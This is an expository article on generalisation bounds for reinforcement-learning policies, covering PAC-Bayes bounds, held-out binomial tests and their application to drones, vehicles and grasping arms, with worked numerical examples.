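# Generalisation bounds for reinforcement-learning policies: how to report them, and when a loose bound supports a safety claim

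## What a generalisation bound says about a policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that picks its next action from what it observes. A drone's policy turns depth readings into steering commands, and a language model's policy turns the text so far into the next piece of text. A *generalisation bound* for a policy is a proved limit, which holds with a stated probability, on how badly the policy can do on average in cases outside its training data.

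Ordinary testing estimates a policy's failure rate by running the policy a few hundred times and counting the failures. A generalisation bound turns such a count into a guarantee, but the guaranteed value is usually well above the error observed in tests. Much of the difficulty in using these bounds is deciding what that difference means.

An *episode*, or rollout, is one complete run of a policy. Its *return* is the total reward the agent collects. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that this total may not exist if an episode can continue indefinitely. Researchers therefore either fix the number of steps or discount rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ for some γ a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value.

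Theorems are often easier to state for a cost, where lower is better. In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) study robots in unfamiliar surroundings and give each episode a cost between 0 and 1. For a drone flying through obstacles, the cost can be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the collision rate. A return G between 0 and G_max can be converted to the cost 1 − G/G_max, so an upper bound on expected cost is equivalent to a lower bound on expected return.

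Majumdar and colleagues use "environment" for everything outside the robot that affects the episode: the positions of the obstacles, a gust of wind, the object that a gripper has to lift. They assume that environments come from some probability distribution D. Nobody has to write D down, which for real obstacle fields would be hopeless. The theory needs only N independent draws from it. The *expected cost* of a policy π is its average over all of D:

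C_D(π) = average of cost(π, E) over environments E from D

The bound limits the policy's expected cost across environments, which nobody can observe directly. Because this cost is an average, a policy with an expected cost of 5% may still fail every time in some rare type of environment.

### Three kinds of new case

Researchers have used "new" in three senses, and a bound for one of them does not carry over to the others.

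In the mildest sense, generalisation means performing well on new random runs in the same environment. A simulated walking robot, for example, may start each episode from slightly different joint positions, and its policy may choose actions partly at random, so episodes differ even though the floor, the robot's body and the laws of motion stay the same. Kirk and colleagues describe this as the classical setting of reinforcement learning, and even here policies often fail on random seeds not used in training. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, 2025) and Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, 2025) both compute bounds for this kind of generalisation.

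New environments from the same distribution are a more demanding test. One example is Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels a program generates from a numerical seed. The standard protocol is to train a policy on 200 levels and then test it on the full range of levels. Flying the drone through a new obstacle field is the same kind of test. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies the idea to a language model, treating each prompt, such as a mathematics problem, as an environment and further prompts from the same source as the new cases.

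The deployment distribution may also differ from the training distribution D, as when engineers train a robot in a simulator and run it in a real warehouse, or train a car in some cities and drive it in others. A sample from D cannot by itself support a guarantee about the new distribution. Majumdar and colleagues have the user assume a cap on how far the deployment distribution lies from D. Their bound grows with the cap, and the guarantee depends on the cap being correct. Zhu and colleagues instead score the finished model on a labelled sample from the new distribution. This requires no cap, but the result covers only that distribution.

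### A probability statement about the draw of the data

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives the typical wording: with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the true error is at most some function of δ and the observed error. For a policy this becomes

Pr over S [ C_D(π) ≤ B(S) ] ≥ 1 − δ

where S is the set of N environments, B(S) is the number that someone computes from them, and δ is the *failure probability*.

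The sample S is random. Once it is drawn, the policy has a fixed true expected cost, and we can't tell whether B(S) is above or below it. If 100 laboratories each draw their own environments and compute a bound with δ = 0.01, on average at most one will publish a bound that is too low. In the claim "at most 10% failures, with δ = 0.01", the 10% limits how often the drone crashes, while δ limits how often a sample gives a bound that is too low. Langford shows that the standard bound from fresh test data does fail in a δ share of draws whenever the true error is large enough.

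A bound is *valid* if all its assumptions are met, so that its stated probability holds. In Langford's setting, the one assumption that nobody can verify is that the examples are independent draws from D. He gives the example of weather forecasting, where the assumption is not quite true but comes close for days that are far apart. The assumption is also easy to violate with policies. If an engineer makes 1,000 obstacle courses by slightly rearranging 50 originals, using N = 1,000 in the formula overstates the independent evidence, which is closer to 50 courses' worth.

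A valid bound can still be useless. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, takes a simple image classifier with about a million weights, each either +1 or −1, and 10,000 training images. The theorem then limits the error rate to a number several times larger than 1. No error rate exceeds 1, so the statement is true and rules out nothing; such a bound is *vacuous*. Most bounds of practical interest fall somewhere between vacuous and exact. The *gap* is the difference between the bound and the observed error, and a bound with a large gap is *loose*, one with a small gap *tight*. (Kirk and colleagues use "generalisation gap" for another quantity, the difference between a policy's performance in its training environments and in its test environments. A policy can have almost none of that and still have a very loose bound.)

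The size of the gap depends partly on whether the same data were used to choose the policy. A *held-out bound* uses fresh runs that were not used to choose it. The number of failures then behaves like the number of heads from a biased coin, so the binomial distribution gives exact limits. A *training-data bound* uses the data from which the policy was chosen. A policy chosen for doing well on S will tend to look better on S than it is, so the bound has to include a penalty. In an example of Alquier's, the best of 100 classifiers errs on 26% of 1,000 examples. With δ = 0.05, a standard bound would be 29.9% if that classifier had been fixed in advance, but it rises to 32.2% because the classifier was chosen using the same examples. The advantage of a training-data bound is that all the data can be used for training, which matters most when data are scarce. However, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues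 (2021) compared the two approaches in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* and found that the sharpest held-out bounds still gave better guarantees on small artificial classification tasks with roughly 30 to 60 examples each.

### The PAC-Bayes-kl bound

A list of 100 candidates has an obvious size to charge for. The set of all possible weights of a neural network does not. PAC-Bayes bounds get round this by replacing the count with a distance between two probability distributions over policies. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". In reinforcement-learning theory the same label usually goes with a different promise, that an algorithm will come close to the best possible policy after so many episodes; Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys that work. The bounds here take a policy as it is and limit its error, however far from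 the best it may be.)

The first distribution is the *prior*, P₀, which the designer fixes before seeing the data that enter the bound. The second is the *posterior*, P, which the designer chooses afterwards by any method. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Tasdighi and colleagues caution that the posterior need not be derived from the prior by Bayes' rule. The prior also doesn't have to be a correct belief, because the bound holds for every prior, though a poor one makes it loose. For neural networks, both distributions are commonly Gaussian, with a bell curve for each weight, and running the policy starts with drawing a set of weights from P.

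In the form that Majumdar and colleagues use, the theorem reads as follows. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and N is at least 8, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the N environments, for every posterior P at once,

kl( Ĉ_S(P) ‖ C_D(P) ) ≤ [ KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln(2√N / δ) ] / N

- Ĉ_S(P) is the observed cost, averaged over the N training environments and over policies from P.
- C_D(P) is the unknown expected cost of policies from P in new environments.
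- KL(P ‖ P₀) is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far training has moved the posterior from the prior. It is 0 if the two coincide. If the prior spreads its weight evenly over M policies and the posterior settles on one of them, it equals ln M, which is the charge for picking one candidate from a list of M.
- ln(2√N / δ) is mainly the charge for confidence. Because δ stands inside a logarithm, extra confidence is cheap.
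- N divides both charges, so more environments shrink them.

Because the bound holds for every posterior P at once, a designer can search through posteriors, keep the one with the lowest bound, and quote that bound without a further correction.

On the left stands the binary KL divergence, which compares two failure rates p and q:

kl(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The binary KL divergence, kl(p ‖ q), measures how badly a true rate q fits an observed rate p. It is 0 when they agree and grows as they move apart. The theorem limits this discrepancy, so the user has to invert the formula to get a limit on the failure rate itself. The *inverse* takes the observed rate p and the allowed discrepancy c, and returns the largest q for which kl(p ‖ q) is at most c. This is the worst true failure rate compatible with the inequality. It has no simple closed formula, but *A General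 Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) computes it by bisection, which repeatedly tests the midpoint of an interval and discards the half that cannot contain the answer.

Suppose a designer has 1,000 training environments. Policies from the posterior fail in 5% of them, the KL divergence between posterior and prior is 10, and δ is 0.01. Then 2√1000 / 0.01 is about 6,325, whose natural logarithm is 8.75, and the right-hand side is (10 + 8.75)/1000 = 0.01875. If the true failure rate were 10%, the discrepancy kl(0.05 ‖ 0.10) would be 0.0167, which is within this limit, so a true rate of 10% remains possible. At 11% the discrepancy is 0.0226, which exceeds it. The highest failure rate within the limit is about 10.4%.

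With probability at least 99% over the draw of the 1,000 environments, the policy's expected failure rate in new environments from the same distribution is at most 10.4%. This bound is 5.4 percentage points above the observed failure rate, partly because the policy was chosen using the same data and partly because there are only 1,000 environments.

The bound is much more sensitive to the KL divergence than to δ. Cutting δ tenfold, to 0.001, raises the bound only to 10.8%, while raising the KL divergence tenfold, from 10 to 100, raises it to 21.5%. A KL divergence of 3,000, which is plausible for a large network with a poorly chosen prior, raises it to about 97%. That bound is technically not vacuous, since the inverse stays below 100% when some runs succeed, but it is too high to reassure anyone.

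A simpler version of the bound adds the square root of half the right-hand side to the observed cost. On the same numbers it gives 14.7%. Majumdar and colleagues minimise this version during training because it is easier to optimise, then compute the tighter one for the final result. The choice of formula alone can therefore change the bound by more than four percentage points for the same policy and data.

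### A guarantee for a random draw

The 10.4% bound in the example applies to the failure rate averaged over both environments and policies. It covers a system that draws a new policy from the posterior for each environment, not any particular policy. The bound would hold if 90% of the posterior's policies never failed and the other 10% always did. A company that drew one policy and installed it in every drone would then have a one-in-ten chance of a fleet that never completes a flight. The theorem also doesn't limit the failure rate of the network with the posterior's average weights, a common shortcut, because that network is a single policy.

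In practice posteriors are often narrow, and the policies in them may behave much alike, but someone has to check this empirically. Alternatively, Alquier gives a bound for a single draw, whose probability guarantee covers both the sample and the draw of the predictor. This bound replaces the KL divergence, which is an average over the whole posterior, with a term that measures how much more weight the posterior gives to the drawn predictor than the prior did. This term can be larger than the KL divergence if the draw is unlucky.

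### Why policies are harder than classifiers

Most of this theory was developed for classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into categories. A classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't change the next photograph, but a policy's mistakes change what it sees later. A driving policy that steers a little too far left will soon face the verge, a view that its training data may hardly have contained. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that this dependence breaks the usual assumption of independent examples from one distribution, and that it often leads to poor performance in both theory and practice.

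The first of two difficulties is that the steps within an episode depend on each other, so 1,000 steps of one flight provide far less evidence than 1,000 flights. The cleanest remedy is to treat a whole episode as a single data point, as Majumdar and colleagues do. The environment takes the place of the photograph and the complete run takes the place of the label. The classifier theorem then applies unchanged, because it requires the environments to be independent but not the steps. Zitouni and colleagues instead use the individual steps and correct for their dependence with the *mixing time*, the number of steps after which the state of the process almost no longer depends on where it started.

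The other difficulty is that a policy shapes its own data. A new classifier can be scored on stored photographs, but a stored flight records what happened under the old policy, and a new policy would have flown somewhere else. Majumdar and colleagues therefore require that the designer can run any candidate policy in every training environment, in a simulator or on the hardware. When only old recordings exist, as in the setting of Zitouni and colleagues, each recorded episode must be weighted by how much more likely the new policy was than the old one to produce it. These weights can become very large, so they are usually capped. If returns are never negative, capping can only understate how well the new policy does, so the bound stays valid but becomes looser.

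## Bounds from fresh test runs

The simplest guarantee is a held-out bound. The tester freezes the policy and runs it on n fresh, independent cases. If each run counts as a success or a failure, the tester needs only n and the number of failures, k, to bound the true failure rate, p. The calculation doesn't depend on the policy's size or how it was trained, so it works even if the supplier keeps the policy's workings secret.

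Hoeffding's inequality gives the quickest bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For 100 runs and δ = 0.05 the square root is 0.122, so the bound lies 12.2 percentage points above the observed rate, whatever that rate is. This is wasteful when failures are rare, because the count then varies much less from one batch of runs to the next than it does when half the runs fail. The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, takes this into account:

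p̄ = the largest p for which Pr( k or fewer failures in n runs ) ≥ δ

If the true failure rate were above p̄, the probability of seeing k or fewer failures in n runs would be below δ. A third formula, the Chernoff bound, limits kl(k/n ‖ p) to at most ln(1/δ)/n. It resembles the PAC-Bayes-kl bound without the KL divergence and the factor 2√N. The three bounds compare as follows for 100 runs at 95% confidence.

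| Failures in 100 runs | Hoeffding | Chernoff | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 13.2% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 17.2% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| 20 | 32.2% | 30.9% | 27.7% |

In the earlier drone example, 50 failures in 1,000 training environments with δ = 0.01 gave a PAC-Bayes bound of 10.4%. If the designer had fixed the policy before seeing those environments, the exact binomial bound would have been 6.8%.

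Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for returns because it holds for any quantity with known limits. If returns lie between 0 and 1,000 and average 900 over 100 runs, the expected return is at least 778 with 95% confidence. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact bound for failures and Hoeffding's for returns to test policies that a buyer can query but not inspect, such as a vendor's controller for radio antennas. A run counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, because a policy could stay within the budget simply by ending every episode immediately. The buyer sets the highest acceptable failure rate in advance and certifies the policy only if the upper bound on its failure rate, not the observed rate, is at or below that limit.

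### Runs without a failure

A policy with failure rate p gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives the exact bound for a clean record:

p̄ = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound after n clean runs is about 3/n. After 100 clean runs, it is 2.95%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean runs, and one failure in those runs raises it to roughly 1.6 in 10,000. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same rule to ordinary software, where a target of one failure in a billion would require about three billion clean executions.

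Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many failure-free runs, whereas lowering the bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many. If no run fails, the bound at a given confidence level depends only on the number of runs. After 100 runs, a flawless policy and one that fails once in 10,000 runs will nearly always both get a bound of 3% at 95% confidence, so that figure mostly reflects how few runs were done.

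Testers can also use the formula to work out how many runs they need. To certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, they need 59 runs without a failure, 93 runs with one failure or 124 runs with two.

### Stopping rules and dependent runs

The tester has to choose one of those three plans before starting. Suppose an engineer plans 59 runs, sees one failure and carries on to 93, hoping for no more failures. For a policy that fails 5% of the time, this raises the chance of passing from 4.8% to 7.5%, and each further extension would raise it again. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) warn in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* that a bound is invalid if testers run the robot until they get enough favourable outcomes, or if conditions drift during testing, for example as the light changes towards sunset. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that robot trials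 can be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or one continuous session. Independence is much easier to arrange in simulation, where GS and colleagues reset the simulator before every episode and draw new starting states and noise.

Testers who want to stop early need a different calculation. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, provide one for comparing a new policy with an old one. Their method resembles a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on the new policy. After each pair of runs, with scores r₁ for the new policy and r₀ for the old, both between 0 and 1, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

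1 + ξ (r₁ − r₀)

where the tester picks the stake ξ, between 0 and 1, before seeing the pair. If the new policy is no better, the wealth does not grow on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The tester can therefore look after every pair of runs, stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20 and declare the new policy better, with at most a 5% chance of a false positive.

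The method needed 598 of the 2,000 budgeted runs on simulated manipulation tasks and 286 of 500 on real robots. Much of the reduction came from giving partial credit for subtasks, since the best sequential test that recorded only success or failure needed 1,280 runs on the simulated tasks. However, the method only determines which policy is better, so both could still be poor.

### Choosing the best of several policies

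An engineer who trains 20 versions of a policy, runs each 100 times and ships the one with the fewest failures cannot use the 3/n rule on that version, because part of its good record is probably luck. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) illustrate this in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* with 100 identical copies of one policy. Each copy gets its own runs and its own bound, and the copy with the luckiest runs gets the lowest bound.

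If K policies are equally good and each bound is wrong with probability exactly δ, the lowest bound is right only when all K are right. With separate runs for each policy, this has probability (1 − δ)ᴷ. For 20 policies and δ = 0.05, the advertised 95% guarantee therefore holds only about 36% of the time. At the other extreme, if one policy is so much better that its costs never overlap with the others', choosing it does not weaken the guarantee. Since nobody knows in advance which case applies, the correction has to cover the worst one.

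The usual correction is to compute each bound with δ/K in place of δ. The probabilities that the K bounds are wrong then add up to at most δ, even if all the policies run on the same cases. If each policy has its own independent runs, the slightly larger value 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K) is enough. When a policy has no failures in n runs, its corrected bound is about ln(K/δ)/n. For 100 runs without a failure, the bound rises from 3.0% to 5.8% with 20 candidates and to 9.4% with 1,000, so even a large search adds only a few percentage points. K has to include every version that the engineer compared on those runs, not only the promising ones.

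It often takes fewer runs to pick the winner on the first batch and then test it alone on a second. The second batch played no part in the choice, so its bound needs no correction. With 20 candidates, running each 100 times and the winner another 100 takes 2,100 runs. If the second batch has no failures, it gives the 3% bound. Reaching 3% through the correction would take about 200 failure-free runs per candidate, or 4,000 in all. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) combines the two methods. It runs several surviving policies on fresh scenarios and also divides the bound's failure probability among them, because the final choice still depends on those scenarios.

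Vincent, Feldman and Schwager tested the correction on a simulated robot hand with 20 candidate plans for turning over an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They ran each plan 30 times, bounded a high percentile of its cost and kept the plan with the lowest bound. They wanted 80% confidence in that plan's bound, so the correction required 98.9% confidence in each of the 20 bounds. In 500 repetitions of the experiment, the uncorrected bound held less than 80% of the time and the corrected one at least 80%.

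The same arithmetic applies when one policy has many certificates. GS and colleagues repeat their test at many combinations of sensor and actuator noise, to map the conditions in which a policy is safe. With 100 combinations and a separate 95% bound for each, on average up to five of the bounds would be too low. A claim about the whole map needs each bound to be computed at δ/100.

### Means and tails in simulation

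A failure rate treats a scratched bumper and a wrecked car alike if both count as failures. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager therefore also bound three properties of a numerical cost, using runs in a simulator:

- **A percentile** (*value at risk*), the cost that a chosen share of runs does not exceed. The bound is simply one of the observed costs, chosen by a binomial calculation. With 59 runs, the largest observed cost is at least the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. This requires no assumption about how large costs can get.
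- **The mean**. Here the tester must know a maximum possible cost, because otherwise a rare and enormous cost that no run has hit could push the mean to any height. The bound takes the cheapest runs, a share √(ln(1/δ)/2n) of the total, and replaces their costs with the maximum. For a cost of 0 or 1 the result is at most Hoeffding's bound. If every one of 100 runs costs 0.3 out of a possible 1, it gives 0.386 where Hoeffding gives 0.422.
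- **The tail average** (*conditional value at risk*), the mean cost of the worst runs. The replacement is the same, but the whole charge now falls on a small part of the distribution. For the worst 5% of runs at 95% confidence, the bound is vacuous until there are about 600 runs, ten times as many as the percentile needs.

They checked these bounds and the exact failure bound on simulated walking and swimming robots, using 100 runs per bound and a target of 80% confidence. They repeated each calculation 1,000 times, and all four bounds held at least 80% of the time. The percentile and failure bounds were quite tight, while those on the mean and the tail average were somewhat loose. The loose bound on the tail average is awkward for a safety case, because the tail average is the only one of the four quantities that measures how bad the worst outcomes are.

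All of these guarantees concern the simulator. They carry over to the real robot only if the simulator reproduces its behaviour exactly, or if the user can cap the difference and add it to the bound. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, drop that requirement by running some cases twice, once in simulation and once on the real robot. Their estimate of real performance is

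average simulated score over many cases + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired cases

The second term corrects the simulator's bias, so a poor simulator makes the interval wide but still valid.

How many real trials this saves depends on how well simulation predicts individual real outcomes. In one test, a robot arm trained to put a tomato on a plate had to pick up other objects. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16, saving over 25% of real trials. In another test, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation saved nothing. More simulation cannot narrow the interval indefinitely, because the correction still comes from only 60 paired cases.

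### The whole distribution, and a measure of tightness

Vincent and colleagues (2024) work with policies that learn by copying human demonstrations, often directly on a real robot with no simulator available. Researchers commonly test such policies with fewer than 50 runs, but *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, says it takes about 100 real runs just to know a success rate to within ten percentage points either way. It also quotes a warning from Kress-Gazit and colleagues that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

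For numerical scores, Vincent and colleagues bound the whole distribution. They plot, for every score x, the share of runs that scored x or less, and raise this curve by a constant ε. With the chosen confidence, the true curve lies entirely on or below the raised one. After seeing the data, a user can read off a pessimistic value for the mean or any percentile, without correcting for having looked at several. Vincent and colleagues compute the smallest ε that gives the chosen confidence. Most researchers use a simpler formula that gives a larger ε. With ten runs at 95% confidence, the smallest ε is 0.369, and the simpler formula gives 0.387.

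For success-or-failure results, they start with Clopper and Pearson's bound, which is slightly too cautious because the number of successes is a whole number and the bound can't match the requested confidence exactly. They remove the excess caution by adding a random number U between 0 and 1 to the count. To measure tightness, they define the *shortage* as the amount by which a lower bound on the success rate falls below the true rate, or zero if it doesn't. They average the shortage over repeated tests, and the largest average across all possible true rates is the *maximum expected shortage*. Given any two of confidence, tightness and number of runs, their software finds the third.

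Their bound is always tighter than Clopper and Pearson's, and noticeably so for small samples. They report how much tighter it is, not how many fewer runs it needs, but the latter is easy to calculate when no run fails. With 100 runs without a failure and a mid-range random draw of U = 0.5, the bound on the failure rate is 2.3% instead of 3.0%. Clopper and Pearson's method would need about 130 failure-free runs to match that. But if U exceeds 0.95, as it does one time in 20, the method bounds the failure rate at zero after any set of runs without a failure, even a set of ten. The 95% guarantee still holds over repeated use, but few regulators would accept such a certificate, and a team could quietly redraw U until it got a bound it liked. For a safety claim, the extra caution of Clopper and Pearson's bound seems worth the additional runs.

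On hardware, they tested a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with nothing else on the table. They added other objects and ran it 50 times in each of two settings. With no other red object in view, it succeeded 38 times, which gives a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate at 95% confidence. With a second red object, it succeeded 4 times, which gives a lower bound of 3.5%. A user who requires 60% success could therefore deploy the robot in the first setting. The maximum expected shortage for 50 runs was 11.8 points, so a bound about 12 points below the observed 76% is roughly what to expect from a test of this size.

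They also reanalysed published trials of two robot policies, RT-2 and VC-1, using a 97.5% bound for each so that both bounds would hold together with 95% confidence. In all three test settings, the lower bound for RT-2 was above the upper bound for VC-1. Unlike a test of which policy is better, these bounds also limit how good or bad each policy's performance could be.

### The price of holding data out

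Holding cases out for testing leaves fewer for training. Foong and colleagues designed their comparison on small datasets to give PAC-Bayes the best chance of offsetting this loss of training data. Each artificial task was to sort points on a line into two classes. For each type of bound, they trained a separate learning algorithm on 80,000 such tasks to minimise that bound, then averaged the bounds over 1,024 new tasks.

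Foong and colleagues found that the best PAC-Bayes bounds, which used 40% of the examples to choose the prior, were slightly lower than any held-out bound from the Chernoff formula. The exact binomial bound, with 40% of the examples for training and 60% for testing, was lower still. This is partly because the standard PAC-Bayes argument can at best match the Chernoff bound, even when the posterior equals the prior and there is no penalty for learning the policy. Its bound is therefore higher than the exact binomial bound by at least the difference between the last two columns of the table above.

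The classifier with the best guarantee trained on only 40% of the examples and had roughly twice the true error of its PAC-Bayes counterpart. It would be the better choice only for someone who needs a certificate more than a low error rate.

To see the size of this trade-off in the drone example, suppose the designer trains on 500 of the 1,000 environments and tests on the other 500. If the policy still fails 5% of the time, the exact bound at 99% confidence is 7.7%, well below the PAC-Bayes bound of 10.4%. If training on half the data raises the observed failure rate to 7.2%, the held-out bound is 10.3%, which is still slightly better than the PAC-Bayes bound, but the drone would crash about 44% more often.

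Foong and colleagues warn that results from such simple tasks may not carry over to realistic data, and they did not study policies. For policies, how much a held-out test set reduces the training data depends mainly on where the environments come from. A simulator that generates obstacle courses on demand can supply 10,000 new ones for testing without shrinking the training set, though this takes computing time. With 60 real objects or a few dozen scanned buildings, each one set aside for testing leaves one fewer for training.

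## Robots in environments they have not seen: PAC-Bayes Control

When real rooms or objects are scarce, a designer may want to compute a guarantee from the same environments used to train the policy. Majumdar and Goldstein showed how to do this for robots in 2018 with a method called PAC-Bayes Control. Majumdar and colleagues extended the method in 2020, adding a grasping arm and flights of a real drone. The method uses a *reduction*, which restates policy learning as classifier learning so that an existing theorem applies without a new proof.

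### From classifiers to policies

A policy turns sensor readings into actions many times per episode. To treat a whole episode as one input and one output, as with a classifier, Majumdar and colleagues work with the policy's *rollout function*. Its input is an environment, in which the robot runs for a fixed number of steps. At each step, the robot reads its sensors, the policy picks an action, and the robot's state changes. The output is the whole sequence of states and actions.

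| Learning a classifier | Learning a policy |
|---|---|
| Photograph | Environment |
| Classifier | Rollout function of the policy |
| Predicted label | Complete sequence of states and actions |
| Loss (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one) | Cost of the episode (1 for a collision, 0 otherwise) |

The PAC-Bayes theorem places no conditions on how the loss is produced, as long as it lies between 0 and 1. It can therefore apply to a robot with complicated dynamics, a camera and a neural network.

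The reduction also removes the need to account for dependence between steps. For a fixed policy, an episode's total cost depends only on the environment, so independent environments give independent costs, however strongly the steps within each episode depend on one another. The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound.

For this to work, "environment" has to include everything random about the episode, such as the starting position. Gusts of wind that change from run to run in the same obstacle field need separate treatment, so Majumdar and colleagues attach them to the policy as an extra random component with the same distribution in the prior and the posterior. Training cannot change the wind, so this component adds nothing to the KL divergence and the bound keeps its form.

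### Two ways to train

One of the two training methods is for a finite list of policies. The simulated test vehicle drives at a fixed 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 cylinders and measures distances along 20 rays. Each policy steers by a weighted sum of inverse distances, so near obstacles turn the vehicle more sharply than far ones. Majumdar and colleagues wrote down 50 such policies, ran all of them in every training environment, and recorded the collisions in a table.

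A posterior over 50 rules is a list of 50 probabilities. Minimising the observed collision rate alone would put all the probability on the rule that collided least often. The PAC-Bayes penalty pulls the list back towards the prior, in which every rule has the same probability. If the size of the penalty is fixed in advance, finding the best list is a convex problem, so a solver cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. PAC-Bayes Control solves this problem for 100 penalty sizes and keeps the list with the lowest bound.

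The other method, for neural networks, uses gradient descent to adjust the mean and spread of each weight's Gaussian posterior. At each step, the algorithm draws random weights from the current posterior, estimates how changing the means and spreads would affect the bound, then adjusts them to lower it.

A collision cost jumps from 0 to 1, so it gives gradient descent no useful gradient. During training, Majumdar and colleagues replace it with a smooth cost based on the vehicle's smallest distance to an obstacle, but they use actual collisions to compute the final bound. They also cannot compute the posterior's average cost exactly, so they draw a large number of policies from it, run each in every training environment, and add a correction for the sampling error. The correction accounts for 0.001 of the bound's total failure probability of 0.01.

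### Guaranteed and measured success in simulation

Each guarantee below has a failure probability of 0.01. Majumdar and colleagues estimated the vehicle's true success rate by sampling 100,000 environments, which makes the sampling error negligible. They estimated the grasping arm's rate on 1,000 new objects, which leaves it uncertain by about 2.4 percentage points either way.

| System | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success | Gap (points) |
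|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 50 rules | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% | 9.1 |
| Vehicle, 50 rules | 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% | 5.1 |
| Vehicle, 50 rules | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% | 3.3 |
| Vehicle, 50 rules | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% | 1.3 |
| Vehicle, adjustable weights | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% | 14.9 |
| Grasping arm, neural network | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% | 11.4 |

With the 50 rules, increasing the number of environments from 100 to 10,000 raised the guarantee by 8.2 points and the measured success rate by 0.4 points. The extra data mostly improved the guarantee, because the robot was already performing about as well as these rules allow.

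The gap is small partly because the list is short. With a uniform prior over 50 policies, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 50, or about 3.9. It therefore adds less to the bound than the confidence term, which is 8.75 for 1,000 environments at 99% confidence. Letting the weights vary freely, instead of choosing from the list, gave a policy that collided less often in new environments (7.5% against 8.7%, both from 100 training environments) but had a guarantee 4.6 points lower. Ranking the two policies by their guarantees would have favoured the one that collided more often.

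A held-out bound would have been much tighter here. Each simulation takes about 0.01 seconds, so running a freshly drawn policy in each of 100,000 new environments would take about 17 minutes on one processor. If 8.8% of those runs ended in a collision, the exact binomial bound at 99% confidence would be 9.0%, compared with the PAC-Bayes bound of 12.1%. The vehicle experiment is best seen as a check of the theory in a case where simulation can closely estimate the true collision rate.

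Grasping is closer to the case where a bound computed from training data is useful, because its objects come from a finite collection. Majumdar and colleagues took 2,000 training objects from ShapeNet, a database of more than 50,000 digital models, and simulated an arm that had to lift each one more than 2 centimetres off a table. The policy passes a depth image through a network that others had trained on photographs. Training on the objects changes only three further layers, so only their weights count towards the KL divergence. The prior centres those weights close to zero, so before any training the arm reaches for roughly the middle of the object, which is a sensible grasp.

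The 11.4-point gap was partly avoidable. Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 policies to estimate the posterior's average cost, compared with 30,000 for the vehicle. If the policies failed on 18% of the training objects, as they did on the test objects, the correction for drawing only 1,000 policies would raise this figure to about 23% before the PAC-Bayes penalty is applied. On the same assumption, 30,000 draws would have lowered the final bound on failures from 29.4% to roughly 25%. Majumdar and colleagues expected more draws to improve the bound but require more computation.

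The penalty also seems to have improved the policy. A network with the same architecture, trained on the 2,000 objects without the penalty, grasped 78.0% of the test objects, four percentage points less than the policy trained with it, and had no guarantee.

### Twenty flights of a real drone

For the hardware test, Majumdar and colleagues flew a 75-gram Parrot Swing drone in a netted area of 7 by 18 metres. The drone had to fly for five seconds at 2 metres per second without hitting a cylinder or the net, and then land safely. They measured how the drone responds to steering commands, built a simulator from the measurements, and optimised a posterior over 100 steering rules in 1,000 simulated environments. The resulting bound guarantees a success rate of at least 88.6% in new environments, again with a 0.01 probability that the bound fails. In the netted area, the drone succeeded in 18 of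 20 trials.

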